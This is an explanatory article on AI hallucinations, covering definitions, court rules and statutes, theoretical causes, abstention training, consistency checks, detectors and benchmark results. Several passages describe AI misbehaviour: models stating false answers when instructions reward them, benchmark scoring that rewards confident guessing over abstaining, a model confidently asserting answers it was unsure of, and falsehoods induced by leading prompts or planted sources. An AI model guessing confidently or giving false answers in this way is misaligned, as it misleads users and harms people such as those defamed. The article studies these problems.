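# Regulating AI Hallucinations: Accidental and Deliberately Induced Falsehoods in Technology and Law

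## What counts as an AI hallucination, and when one is deliberate

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output that is false or unsupported but reads as a statement of fact. A chatbot hallucinates when it names the wrong capital for a country or gives a convincing reference to a book that doesn't exist. The word reached the general public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, courts have fined lawyers over invented quotations, and people have sued AI companies for defamation. Most false output is accidental, but users can provoke it or ask for it directly, and outsiders can plant false material where a system will pick it up. These differences matter in law because the outcome often depends on who knew or intended what, and on how accurate the system was required to be.

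Most of the output in dispute comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. *SB 574* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on lawyers' use of AI, explains how they work. Engineers break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed an incomplete sequence to a neural network, which predicts the next token. If the prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce the error. This repeats until the network can reliably imitate human writing. To answer a question, the finished model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts the next. No step in this process checks whether the text is true. Most writing that mentions the capital of France mentions Paris, so the most likely continuation there is also true.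 When the training text contains little about a subject, the model still produces a likely continuation, which may be false but is just as grammatical and sounds just as confident. The committee also holds that such models do not understand the text they produce, but this is disputed and the explanation does not depend on it. Further training and retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and answers from them, can raise the share of true answers but cannot guarantee that a given answer is true.

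### Where the term comes from

The term "hallucination" first had a favourable sense in AI. Eric Mjolsness introduced it in a 1986 doctoral thesis, and in computer vision it came to mean improving an image by adding detail. In 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a method for "face hallucination", which sharpened a low-resolution picture of a face by making up plausible detail. Machine translation researchers used the word for a fault in the 2000s. Andrej Karpathy used it in a 2015 blog post about an early language model that generated an incorrect citation link, and in 2017 a group at Google applied it to translations that bore no relation to the source text. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, the company warned of hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". The Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense in 2023. Engineers still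 use the word both for departures from a source and for falsehoods about the world.

### Technical definitions

The research survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a hallucination as fluent, grammatical text that is inaccurate or lacks support in outside evidence. It follows earlier research in dividing hallucinations into two groups.

A factuality error contradicts real-world facts. "Regulating AI Hallucinations" gives the example of a model that names Jeddah, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. The paper also includes pure fabrication in this group, such as when a model is asked who first travelled to Mars and answers that Sarah Collins did in 2022.

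A faithfulness error departs from the user's source or instruction. For example, a user might give a model a passage about how plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems, ask what the harms are, and be told that plastic pollution disrupts recycling in cities. That may well be true, but it is not in the passage. Alansari and Luqman also count ignored instructions, such as giving an English sentence when the user asked for an Arabic translation, and faulty logic, such as answering 50 to 5 + 5 × 5. Faithfulness errors and factual errors can overlap, as in the last example, where the answer is also factually wrong because the correct result is 30.

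An invented source is a factuality error that also lends false support to the claim it accompanies. In November 2022 Meta published Galactica, a language model for scientific writing. When asked to draft a paper on creating avatars, it cited a nonexistent paper and attributed it to a real researcher in that field. Meta withdrew Galactica after two days.

Researchers also use an older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, but the surveys define them differently. For Alansari and Luqman, an extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source does not contain, even if it is correct. Their example is a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or with reality.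 If the 1797 detail is true, it is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second. Two testers could therefore mark the same answers and report different hallucination rates (the share of outputs they judge false or unsupported).

A mathematical definition exists too. Cossio reproduces it from a paper titled *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Let $f$ be a function that gives the one correct output $f(s)$ for every possible input $s$ in the set $S$, and let $h[i]$ be the model at training stage $i$. The model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if

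$$\forall i \in \mathbb{N},\ \exists s \in S \text{ such that } h[i](s) \neq f(s).$$

In words, however long training goes on, there is always some input that the model gets wrong. This definition suits proofs about the limits of training, its original purpose, but is much less useful for judging an answer. Tone and confidence don't affect it, and an abstention, where the system declines to answer because it is unsure, counts as wrong whenever a correct answer exists. It also describes a model across its whole training, whereas a court needs to know about one particular sentence.

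### The dispute over the word

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the term "confabulation" to "hallucination". The generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines confabulation as false content that a system states confidently and that may mislead users. The definition also covers output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts an earlier statement in the same context, so it includes both factuality and faithfulness errors. NIST explains in a footnote that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because these terms attribute human characteristics to something that is not human.

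"Confabulation" only partly answers the objection, because it is also a clinical word, used for the false memories that some patients produce without meaning to deceive anyone. It fits better than "hallucination", which means false perception, since a chatbot answering from its training has perceived nothing. But it also suggests that nobody meant to deceive, which is untrue of some false output.

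Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, propose replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reprints, Frankfurt says that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and need not say anything false. Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, which is speech produced with indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which requires an active attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is up to. They classify ChatGPT's output as at least soft bullshit.

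If indifference to truth is what makes a sentence bullshit, ChatGPT's true answers qualify along with its false ones. The label therefore draws attention to how a model produces text, but it is useless for counting errors. A published reply, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, disputes that Frankfurt's category, which is partly moral, applies to language models at all. The objection has some merit, because indifference is a failing in a speaker who could have cared. Developers also train these systems to give correct answers, so the product reflects some human regard for truth, even though the training only partly succeeds.

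Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who test legal AI should ask whether each consequential legal claim has "warrant", rather than treat hallucination mainly as the invention of cases. A claim has warrant if the authority behind it licenses it. They write this as a relation $W(c, a, k)$ between a claim $c$, an authority $a$ and a legal context $k$, which includes jurisdiction, date and the stage of the proceedings. The relation holds if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current, and has the legal standing the system gives it.

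Their main example concerns a person who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a chatbot whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The chatbot says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists and does set a 30-day deadline for appeals, but the next provision, 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who asked on day 40 and believed the answer would give up an appeal they could still file. A checker who looked only for invented citations would miss the error.

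Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on 18 short answers to six questions, from which they drew 42 pairs of claim and authority. They wrote the answers by hand, so the exercise shows that the labels can distinguish such errors but doesn't measure how often real systems make them. They concede this, and add that their case would weaken if warrant scores rarely changed the verdict of existing tests. They answer the complaint that law is too contested to label by saying that annotators should mark unsettled questions as unsettled. The expert time required is a harder objection, since they estimate that a test of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours.

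They are right about the harm, since the client with the wrong deadline is just as badly off even though the rule was real. It is less clear that "hallucination" is the right word, because a solicitor who made the same error would have made a mistake of law. Using one word for invented cases and misapplied rules also hides a difference in how easily people can detect them. Anyone with a database can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but recognising that a real rule does not apply takes legal training. Other scholars think even accuracy is too narrow a goal for these systems.

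### Hallucination and lying

A person lies by stating what he believes to be false. Whether a language model believes anything is an open question in philosophy, but we can instead compare a false statement with the model's other answers. Suppose a model is asked many times, in neutral prompts, for the capital of Saudi Arabia and always answers Riyadh, but answers Jeddah once its instructions reward that answer. The neutral answers show that it represents Riyadh as the capital, so ignorance does not explain the falsehood, and "lie" is a fair description. If the neutral answers vary among Riyadh, Jeddah and Dammam, the model has no settled answer, and the error is a hallucination.

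A single contradiction is weak evidence of a lie, because models contradict themselves for many reasons, and NIST counts self-contradiction as a form of confabulation. The evidence is strong only when the model's answers to neutral prompts are stable and it gives the false answer where something in the instructions or the situation favours it. Even then, some cases are hard to classify as lies. A model that writes a dishonest character's lines for a novelist isn't lying to anyone. A model that gives way when a user insists on Jeddah would fail the comparison, but the user already held the false belief, and "giving way" describes the event better than "lying".

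### Whose intention lies behind a false output

The law attributes intention to people and companies, so for legal purposes it is more useful to classify falsehoods by the role of the people around the model. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, arranges inaccuracies on a ring according to how much human agency goes into them. Deliberate deception and badly written prompts are at the bottom, falsehoods that stem from well-meant safety measures are further round, and hallucinations are at the top, where a user starts the process but does not control which falsehood comes out. The ring illustrates agency well, but it groups deliberate deception with careless prompting, which a judge would have to separate.

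A hypothetical example shows how falsehoods can be sorted by intention. Dora Pellwick, an accountant in Leeds, has never been charged with a crime. A chatbot writes, "Dora Pellwick went to prison for fraud in 2019."

| Whose intention | How the sentence comes about | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | A prospective client asks who Pellwick is, and the chatbot generates the sentence | Accidental hallucination |
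| The prompting user's | A rival tries one leading question after another until the chatbot produces it | Induced hallucination |
| An outsider's | Someone posts a fake news report where the chatbot will find it, and the chatbot repeats it to the client | Planted falsehood |
| The provider's | The company that offers the chatbot writes the accusation into its standing instructions | The provider's own false statement |
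| The person's who orders the text | A user who knows the truth asks for a news story about the conviction, and gets one | Falsehood made to order |

The words are the same in each case and would do Pellwick the same damage if they spread, but the technical description differs. In the planted case, the chatbot has accurately repeated a false source. In the made-to-order case, it has followed its instructions exactly, and many engineers would not call the result a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman distinguish hallucination from creative writing partly because the designer or user typically does not intend a hallucination. Provoked output is harder to classify, because Cossio lists adversarial prompts, which users write to make a system fail, among the causes of hallucination. NIST more simply distinguishes misinformation, which is spread unintentionally, from disinformation, which is spread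 with explicit intent to deceive or harm.

Some cases don't fit neatly into one row. Suppose the client has heard a rumour and asks how long Pellwick spent in prison. The question provokes the false answer, but the client wants the truth, so the answer is induced by cause but accidental by intention. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented a false claim as fact. Shao reports that it had cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Someone wrote that falsehood on purpose, but to amuse human readers, so it belongs with the accidents and not with planted material. The parties may also disagree about which row a case belongs in. When the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false output, Google argued that a user had induced it.

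A provider knows that some of its system's answers will be false, but it doesn't intend any particular falsehood. If Pellwick writes to the company with proof that the sentence is false and the chatbot keeps producing it, the company knows about that specific falsehood but still has not set out to defame her. Much of the litigation over false output depends on what a company must do once it has this knowledge.

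### The term in statutes and court rules

Lawmakers have started to use the word "hallucinated" without defining it. On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 574, the bill that the Assembly committee had analysed in July. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk* described it as the first legislation of its kind in the nation. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), requires lawyers who use generative AI to take reasonable steps to correct "any erroneous or hallucinated output". The legislature defined "generative artificial intelligence" and listed nine kinds of personal identifying information, but it did not define "hallucinated". It borrowed the phrase, which already appeared in a California standard for judges, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, and which the Santa Clara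 County Superior Court uses in a local rule.

Taken literally, "erroneous or hallucinated" implies that some hallucinated output is not erroneous. An engineer could cite the true but unsupported remark about 1797 as an example. California's legislators probably did not intend this distinction, and it makes little practical difference as long as lawyers must deal with both kinds of output.

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in force since 1 June, comes a little closer to a definition. It defines "artificial intelligence" but not "hallucination". However, an appendix contains an optional model rule for individual courts, which warns that AI tools can generate fabricated information or fictitious citations, "commonly known as hallucinations". That description covers invented material but not a real case that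 a brief misdescribes. Florida's supreme court addressed both problems without relying on the word. Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that lawyers there must certify that the rulings they cite exist and that they have referenced them accurately. The same article treats hallucinations as another name for "AI slop", which more often means low-quality AI-generated content, whether true or false.

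The broadest official definition is in guidance for judges in England and Wales, which does not have the force of law. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) describes hallucinations as "incorrect or misleading results that AI models generate". It mentions made-up cases, wrong or misleading statements of law, and factual errors, so practically any mistake by a chatbot qualifies. A pending New York bill on chatbot liability does not use the term in its title, *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information* (PolicyRisk). Neither California's statute nor New York's rule contains a definition, though another legislature may have enacted one.

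Courts have managed without a definition of AI hallucination because their existing rules rarely depend on how a falsehood arose. An article in the National Law Review makes this point about Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law warrants its legal contentions. A fake citation breaches that rule whether a person or a machine made it up. The judge has to find out whether the case exists and what the lawyer did to check, but doesn't have to decide whether the citation is a hallucination.

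When a false statement has harmed someone, the kind of liability that applies matters far more than what the statement is called. Under fault-based liability, Dora Pellwick would have to prove that the defendant was careless or acted with intent, so the row of the table her case fell into would matter a great deal. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm that a defect caused even if it took every reasonable care, so the dispute would be about whether a system that produces such a sentence is defective.

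## Why language models fabricate, and what lowers the rate

Whether a provider was careless depends partly on what it could have done to prevent a false answer, which depends on why language models give them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, makes some false statements almost certain. Later training could remove many of them, they say, but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech.

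When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Writing true text and recognising it

The first part of the argument connects writing a text with judging whether a text is valid. All the plausible texts that a model could produce are divided into a set $V$ of valid texts and a set $E$ of errors. The model assigns each text a probability, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability of the texts in $E$.

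Now imagine a test in which half the items come from the training data, which the authors assume contains no falsehoods, and half are errors picked at random from $E$. The task is to say which items are valid. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and as an "error" otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Kalai and colleagues prove that

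$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability of those texts in the training distribution.

The proof handles the two ways of failing the test separately. First, a model may rate a false text above the threshold, which means it generates that text with a probability of more than $1/|E|$. Each false text makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so misjudging one adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the share of misjudged items. Second, a model may rate valid texts below the threshold. Suppose such texts make up 30% of the training distribution. A calibrated model then gives about 30% of its own probability to texts below the threshold. Valid texts can account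 for very little of this, since there are at most $|V|$ of them and each gets $1/|E|$ or less. The rest must go to errors.

A small example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has learned the form of a birthday statement but none of the dates for a group of 1,000 people. Ignoring leap days, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model spreads its probability evenly, so each statement gets slightly less than 1/364,000, and as a judge the model rejects them all. It misjudges every true statement, which is half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. Its $\delta$ is zero and $|V|/|E|$ is 1/364. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, and the actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

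Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training keeps making such improvements.

### Facts that appear once

A language model can learn to spell a word correctly from examples of other words because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If it has never seen the date, it can only guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this will happen with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which many single sightings suggest that much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has recorded only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

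In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Strictly, the facts seen once are a gauge of how many facts the model has not seen at all. It may well have memorised some of the single mentions. For arbitrary facts of this kind, the theorem says that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err} \ \ge\ \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta ,$$

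where $\text{sr}$ is the share of training examples that are single mentions, $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. The third term matters more than the 20% illustration suggests. With a million examples it is about 0.12, which brings the guaranteed minimum down from 20% to about 8% even for a perfectly calibrated model. With a billion it is about half a percentage point. The authors also describe a procedure that comes close to the minimum, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

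This explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since those appear often in the training data. It is a weaker explanation for invented references, the hallucinations that have caused most trouble in court. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles should also appear many times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues concede in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that Nature published in April 2026, that references have nonetheless been a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would.

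Letter counting is another case where the error comes from the model itself. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". It receives the word as tokens (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got the correct answer, 1.

### What the theorem leaves open

The assumption of clean training data makes the result stronger, because real training text contains falsehoods that a model can also repeat. Other assumptions limit it. The theorem treats an answer with one wrong date and an invented biography as equal errors, and it leaves out questions with a hidden ambiguity. The 2025 paper extends an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which used an odder definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in that earlier framework is whatever the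 source of the training documents contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The newer theorem lets the analyst decide which texts are errors.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the model is calibrated. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because its $\delta$ is very large. The result therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained. Chatbots go through further training, after which they are often less well calibrated, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. So the theorem explains why fabrication starts in pretraining but doesn't show that it must continue after further training. It does imply, according to Kalai and colleagues, that removing every falsehood from the training text and adding examples of "I don't know" would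 not be enough to stop fabrication.

### Tests that reward guessing

The second part of the explanation is that most tests of language models reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined were graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

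OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

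This shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. The example also suggests that they don't always follow it, since OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy.

### A scoring rule that makes abstention pay

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and score accordingly. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. A model with a probability $p$ of being right expects

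$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60% sure then expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ from answering and should abstain. Under ordinary scoring it expects $+0.6$ and should guess. At 80% confidence it expects $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = +0.2$ under the new rule and should answer.

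Several school and university entrance exams have already used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add two suggestions: stating the penalty in the question, which they call an "open rubric", and doing so in the main tests that developers already compete on, since few people pay attention to separate tests of hallucination. Stating the penalty also helps distinguish abstention due to missing knowledge from abstention due to caution. When GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of questions and scored 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%.

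However, telling a model the penalty was not enough to make it cautious. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero on SimpleQA with stated penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. Real users also hardly ever state a threshold. An invented expansion of an acronym does little damage, while an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone, and a chatbot has to work out from the question alone how careful to be.

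### Training a model to abstain

Developers can build the same kind of penalty into training. In reinforcement learning, a model answers each training question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes those that beat the group's average more likely. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared different ways of scoring on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. These are the results on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, in per cent:

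| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, prompt allows abstention | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| Right +1, abstention 0, wrong −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

The second row is good evidence for the claim about incentives, because rewarding only right answers removed abstention completely. The third row shows the opposite problem, too much abstention. Early in training, the model often produces groups of answers that are all either wrong or abstentions. In those groups an abstention always scores above the average, so training pushes the model to abstain before it has learned which questions it could answer. KARL rewards abstention only if none of the sampled answers to that question was right. Otherwise it penalises an abstention as heavily as an error. It also starts with a stage that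 mostly rewards right answers and turns to abstention afterwards.

Gao and colleagues describe KARL as reducing hallucination while maintaining accuracy. That is true on this test when KARL is compared with the untrained model, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points on another test, TriviaQA. Compared with training for right answers alone, KARL lowered the share of right answers by 13.6 points and the share of wrong answers by 27 points. That trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good, which is surely true of most legal and medical questions.

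Other methods involve the same trade-off. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for abstaining directly controls the balance between accuracy and hallucination. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust that reward during training and report no loss of accuracy against their baseline. Their method had a modest advantage over a fixed reward, beating it on 17 of 31 question sets.

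### Retrieval

Retrieval helps with rare facts because the system adds the passages it finds to the model's input. A birthday that appeared only once in the training data, or not at all, may be in the first search result.

Retrieval leaves several sources of error in place. The search may return nothing useful or the wrong document, and the model may misreport a correct passage, which is a faithfulness error. Better documents don't stop a model from miscounting letters. If outsiders have planted false material, the search may return it. *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026) cites an evaluation in which legal research tools that use retrieval still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

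When a search fails, the model must again either guess or abstain, and Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still favours guessing. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) therefore rewards search agents, models that run their own searches, for abstaining during training. Before this training, the method estimates the agent's probability $p$ of answering each question correctly and sets the basic reward for abstaining at $1-p$. If the agent gets a question right 80% of the time, abstaining earns 0.2 and answering earns 0.8 on average. If it is right only 10% of the time, abstaining earns 0.9. A further penalty applies when the agent abstains too often.

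### Checking whether repeated answers agree

A model that has no settled answer tends to give different answers when asked again, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy, which they published in Nature in 2024. The system samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates

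$$-\sum_k P(C_k)\,\ln P(C_k),$$

where $P(C_k)$ is the share of answers in group $C_k$. Suppose a model names the capital of Saudi Arabia ten times. If all ten answers say Riyadh, in whatever words, the entropy is 0. If five say Riyadh, three Jeddah and two Dammam, it is about 1.03. The system can abstain or show a warning above a chosen level. Grouping by meaning is the essential step, because "Riyadh" and "The capital is Riyadh" differ as text but not as answers.

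Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler check of the same kind on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The figures below are percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

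| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

With three of the models, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. It worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had already abstained on about a third of the questions. The check also removed right answers from every model, so a product judged on accuracy would score lower. It takes three calls to the model instead of one, so it costs more and takes longer.

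Agreement between a model's answers is also weak evidence that they are true, because a model may repeat a falsehood every time if it is common in the training text. Alansari and Luqman note that consistency checks struggle with subtle factual errors, and that methods based on a model's uncertainty often miss high-confidence errors. In Dora Pellwick's case, a consistency check would probably catch a conviction that changed from answer to answer, but not one the model had learned from a false story repeated on many websites.

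### Detectors that read internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these while the model answers questions with known answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the mark from the activations. The classifier can then score how likely the model is to get a new question wrong, without the model having to answer more than once.

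The method relies on a model's activations containing information about accuracy that is missing from the wording of its answer, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that they contain it. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A good detector could flag such answers for the user.

Detectors of this kind need many correctly labelled examples and access to the inside of the model, which a provider has but a law firm renting a closed model over the internet doesn't. Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single detection method works well in all circumstances and recommend combining methods, for example by adding retrieval to a trained detector.

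### Automatic citation checks

A program can look up a cited case in a database as easily as a person can, but establishing whether the case supports the claim is harder. Demir tested models on a narrow version of that task using CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions that each cite an earlier case. The summary of what the earlier case decided is missing, and the model picks it from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items replaced the correct summary with a similar one from another case.

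When the correct summary was missing, six ordinary language models still picked a wrong one in 38% to 86% of items. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong summary in 30% of the items without a correct summary. But it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the items with a correct summary, while every ordinary model did so in fewer than 8%.

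Combining the two types of model worked better. Demir accepted the answer of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the ordinary models, only if a decision model agreed with it, and sent the other items to a person. This halved the number of wrong citations. The extra check adds little computing cost, as one decision model matched Gemini on the standard test at about 1/55 of the price. The main expense is the lawyer's time reviewing the other items. Demir used mostly cheap language models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the 38% to 86% range is weak evidence of how the most capable models would do with more time to think.

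### Error rates in late 2026

The newest models still give wrong answers to hard factual questions, and the reported rate depends heavily on the denominator. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

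In December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% right and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so Fable 5.2's rate is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%.

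Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. When it didn't answer correctly, it almost always abstained or gave a partial answer. But the three most accurate models were all versions of Fable 5.2. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. This fits OpenAI's point that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with a little ability has to work out whether it can answer correctly.

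Companies' own figures need similar care. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. A few hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI had lowered the published rate to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance.

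Newer models don't always abstain more often than older ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it doesn't look anything up. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

### Is hallucination unavoidable?

The mathematical definition that Cossio reproduces comes from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu and colleagues, 2024), which also uses an old technique from mathematical logic to prove that no amount of training can eliminate hallucination. Xu and colleagues list every model that a training procedure could produce and every possible question. They then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model on the list therefore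 gets at least one question wrong.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have only been pretrained. As a counterexample, they describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It never hallucinates, because it answers only questions it can look up or calculate, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and says "I don't know" to everything else.

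Both arguments are sound because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count abstentions as hallucinations, while Kalai and colleagues count only false statements. Suppose a client asks a chatbot whether Dora Pellwick, who has no criminal record, has one, and it says "I don't know." It has hallucinated under the first definition. Under the second, its answer is proper, as it would be to anyone concerned with her reputation.

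A better objection to the reply is that the program with the database is of little use, and other theoretical work supports this objection. Kalai and colleagues themselves report that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. A provider that wants its chatbot to answer almost anything therefore has to accept some errors.

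None of these theorems establishes how many errors a model must make. One wrong answer in a billion would satisfy Xu and colleagues' proof. The experiments with consistency checks and abstention training show that developers can greatly reduce errors if they accept fewer answers. A provider that says hallucinations are unavoidable is right about its product as a whole, but the provider has still chosen how confident the system must be before answering a question about a named person.

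## False answers provoked by false prompts: a clinical test

Abstention training and consistency checks target questions a model can't answer, but other errors begin with a falsehood in the question. If a doctor asks about a patient with a disease that doesn't exist, a chatbot may explain the disease and recommend a treatment. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, measured how often this happens.

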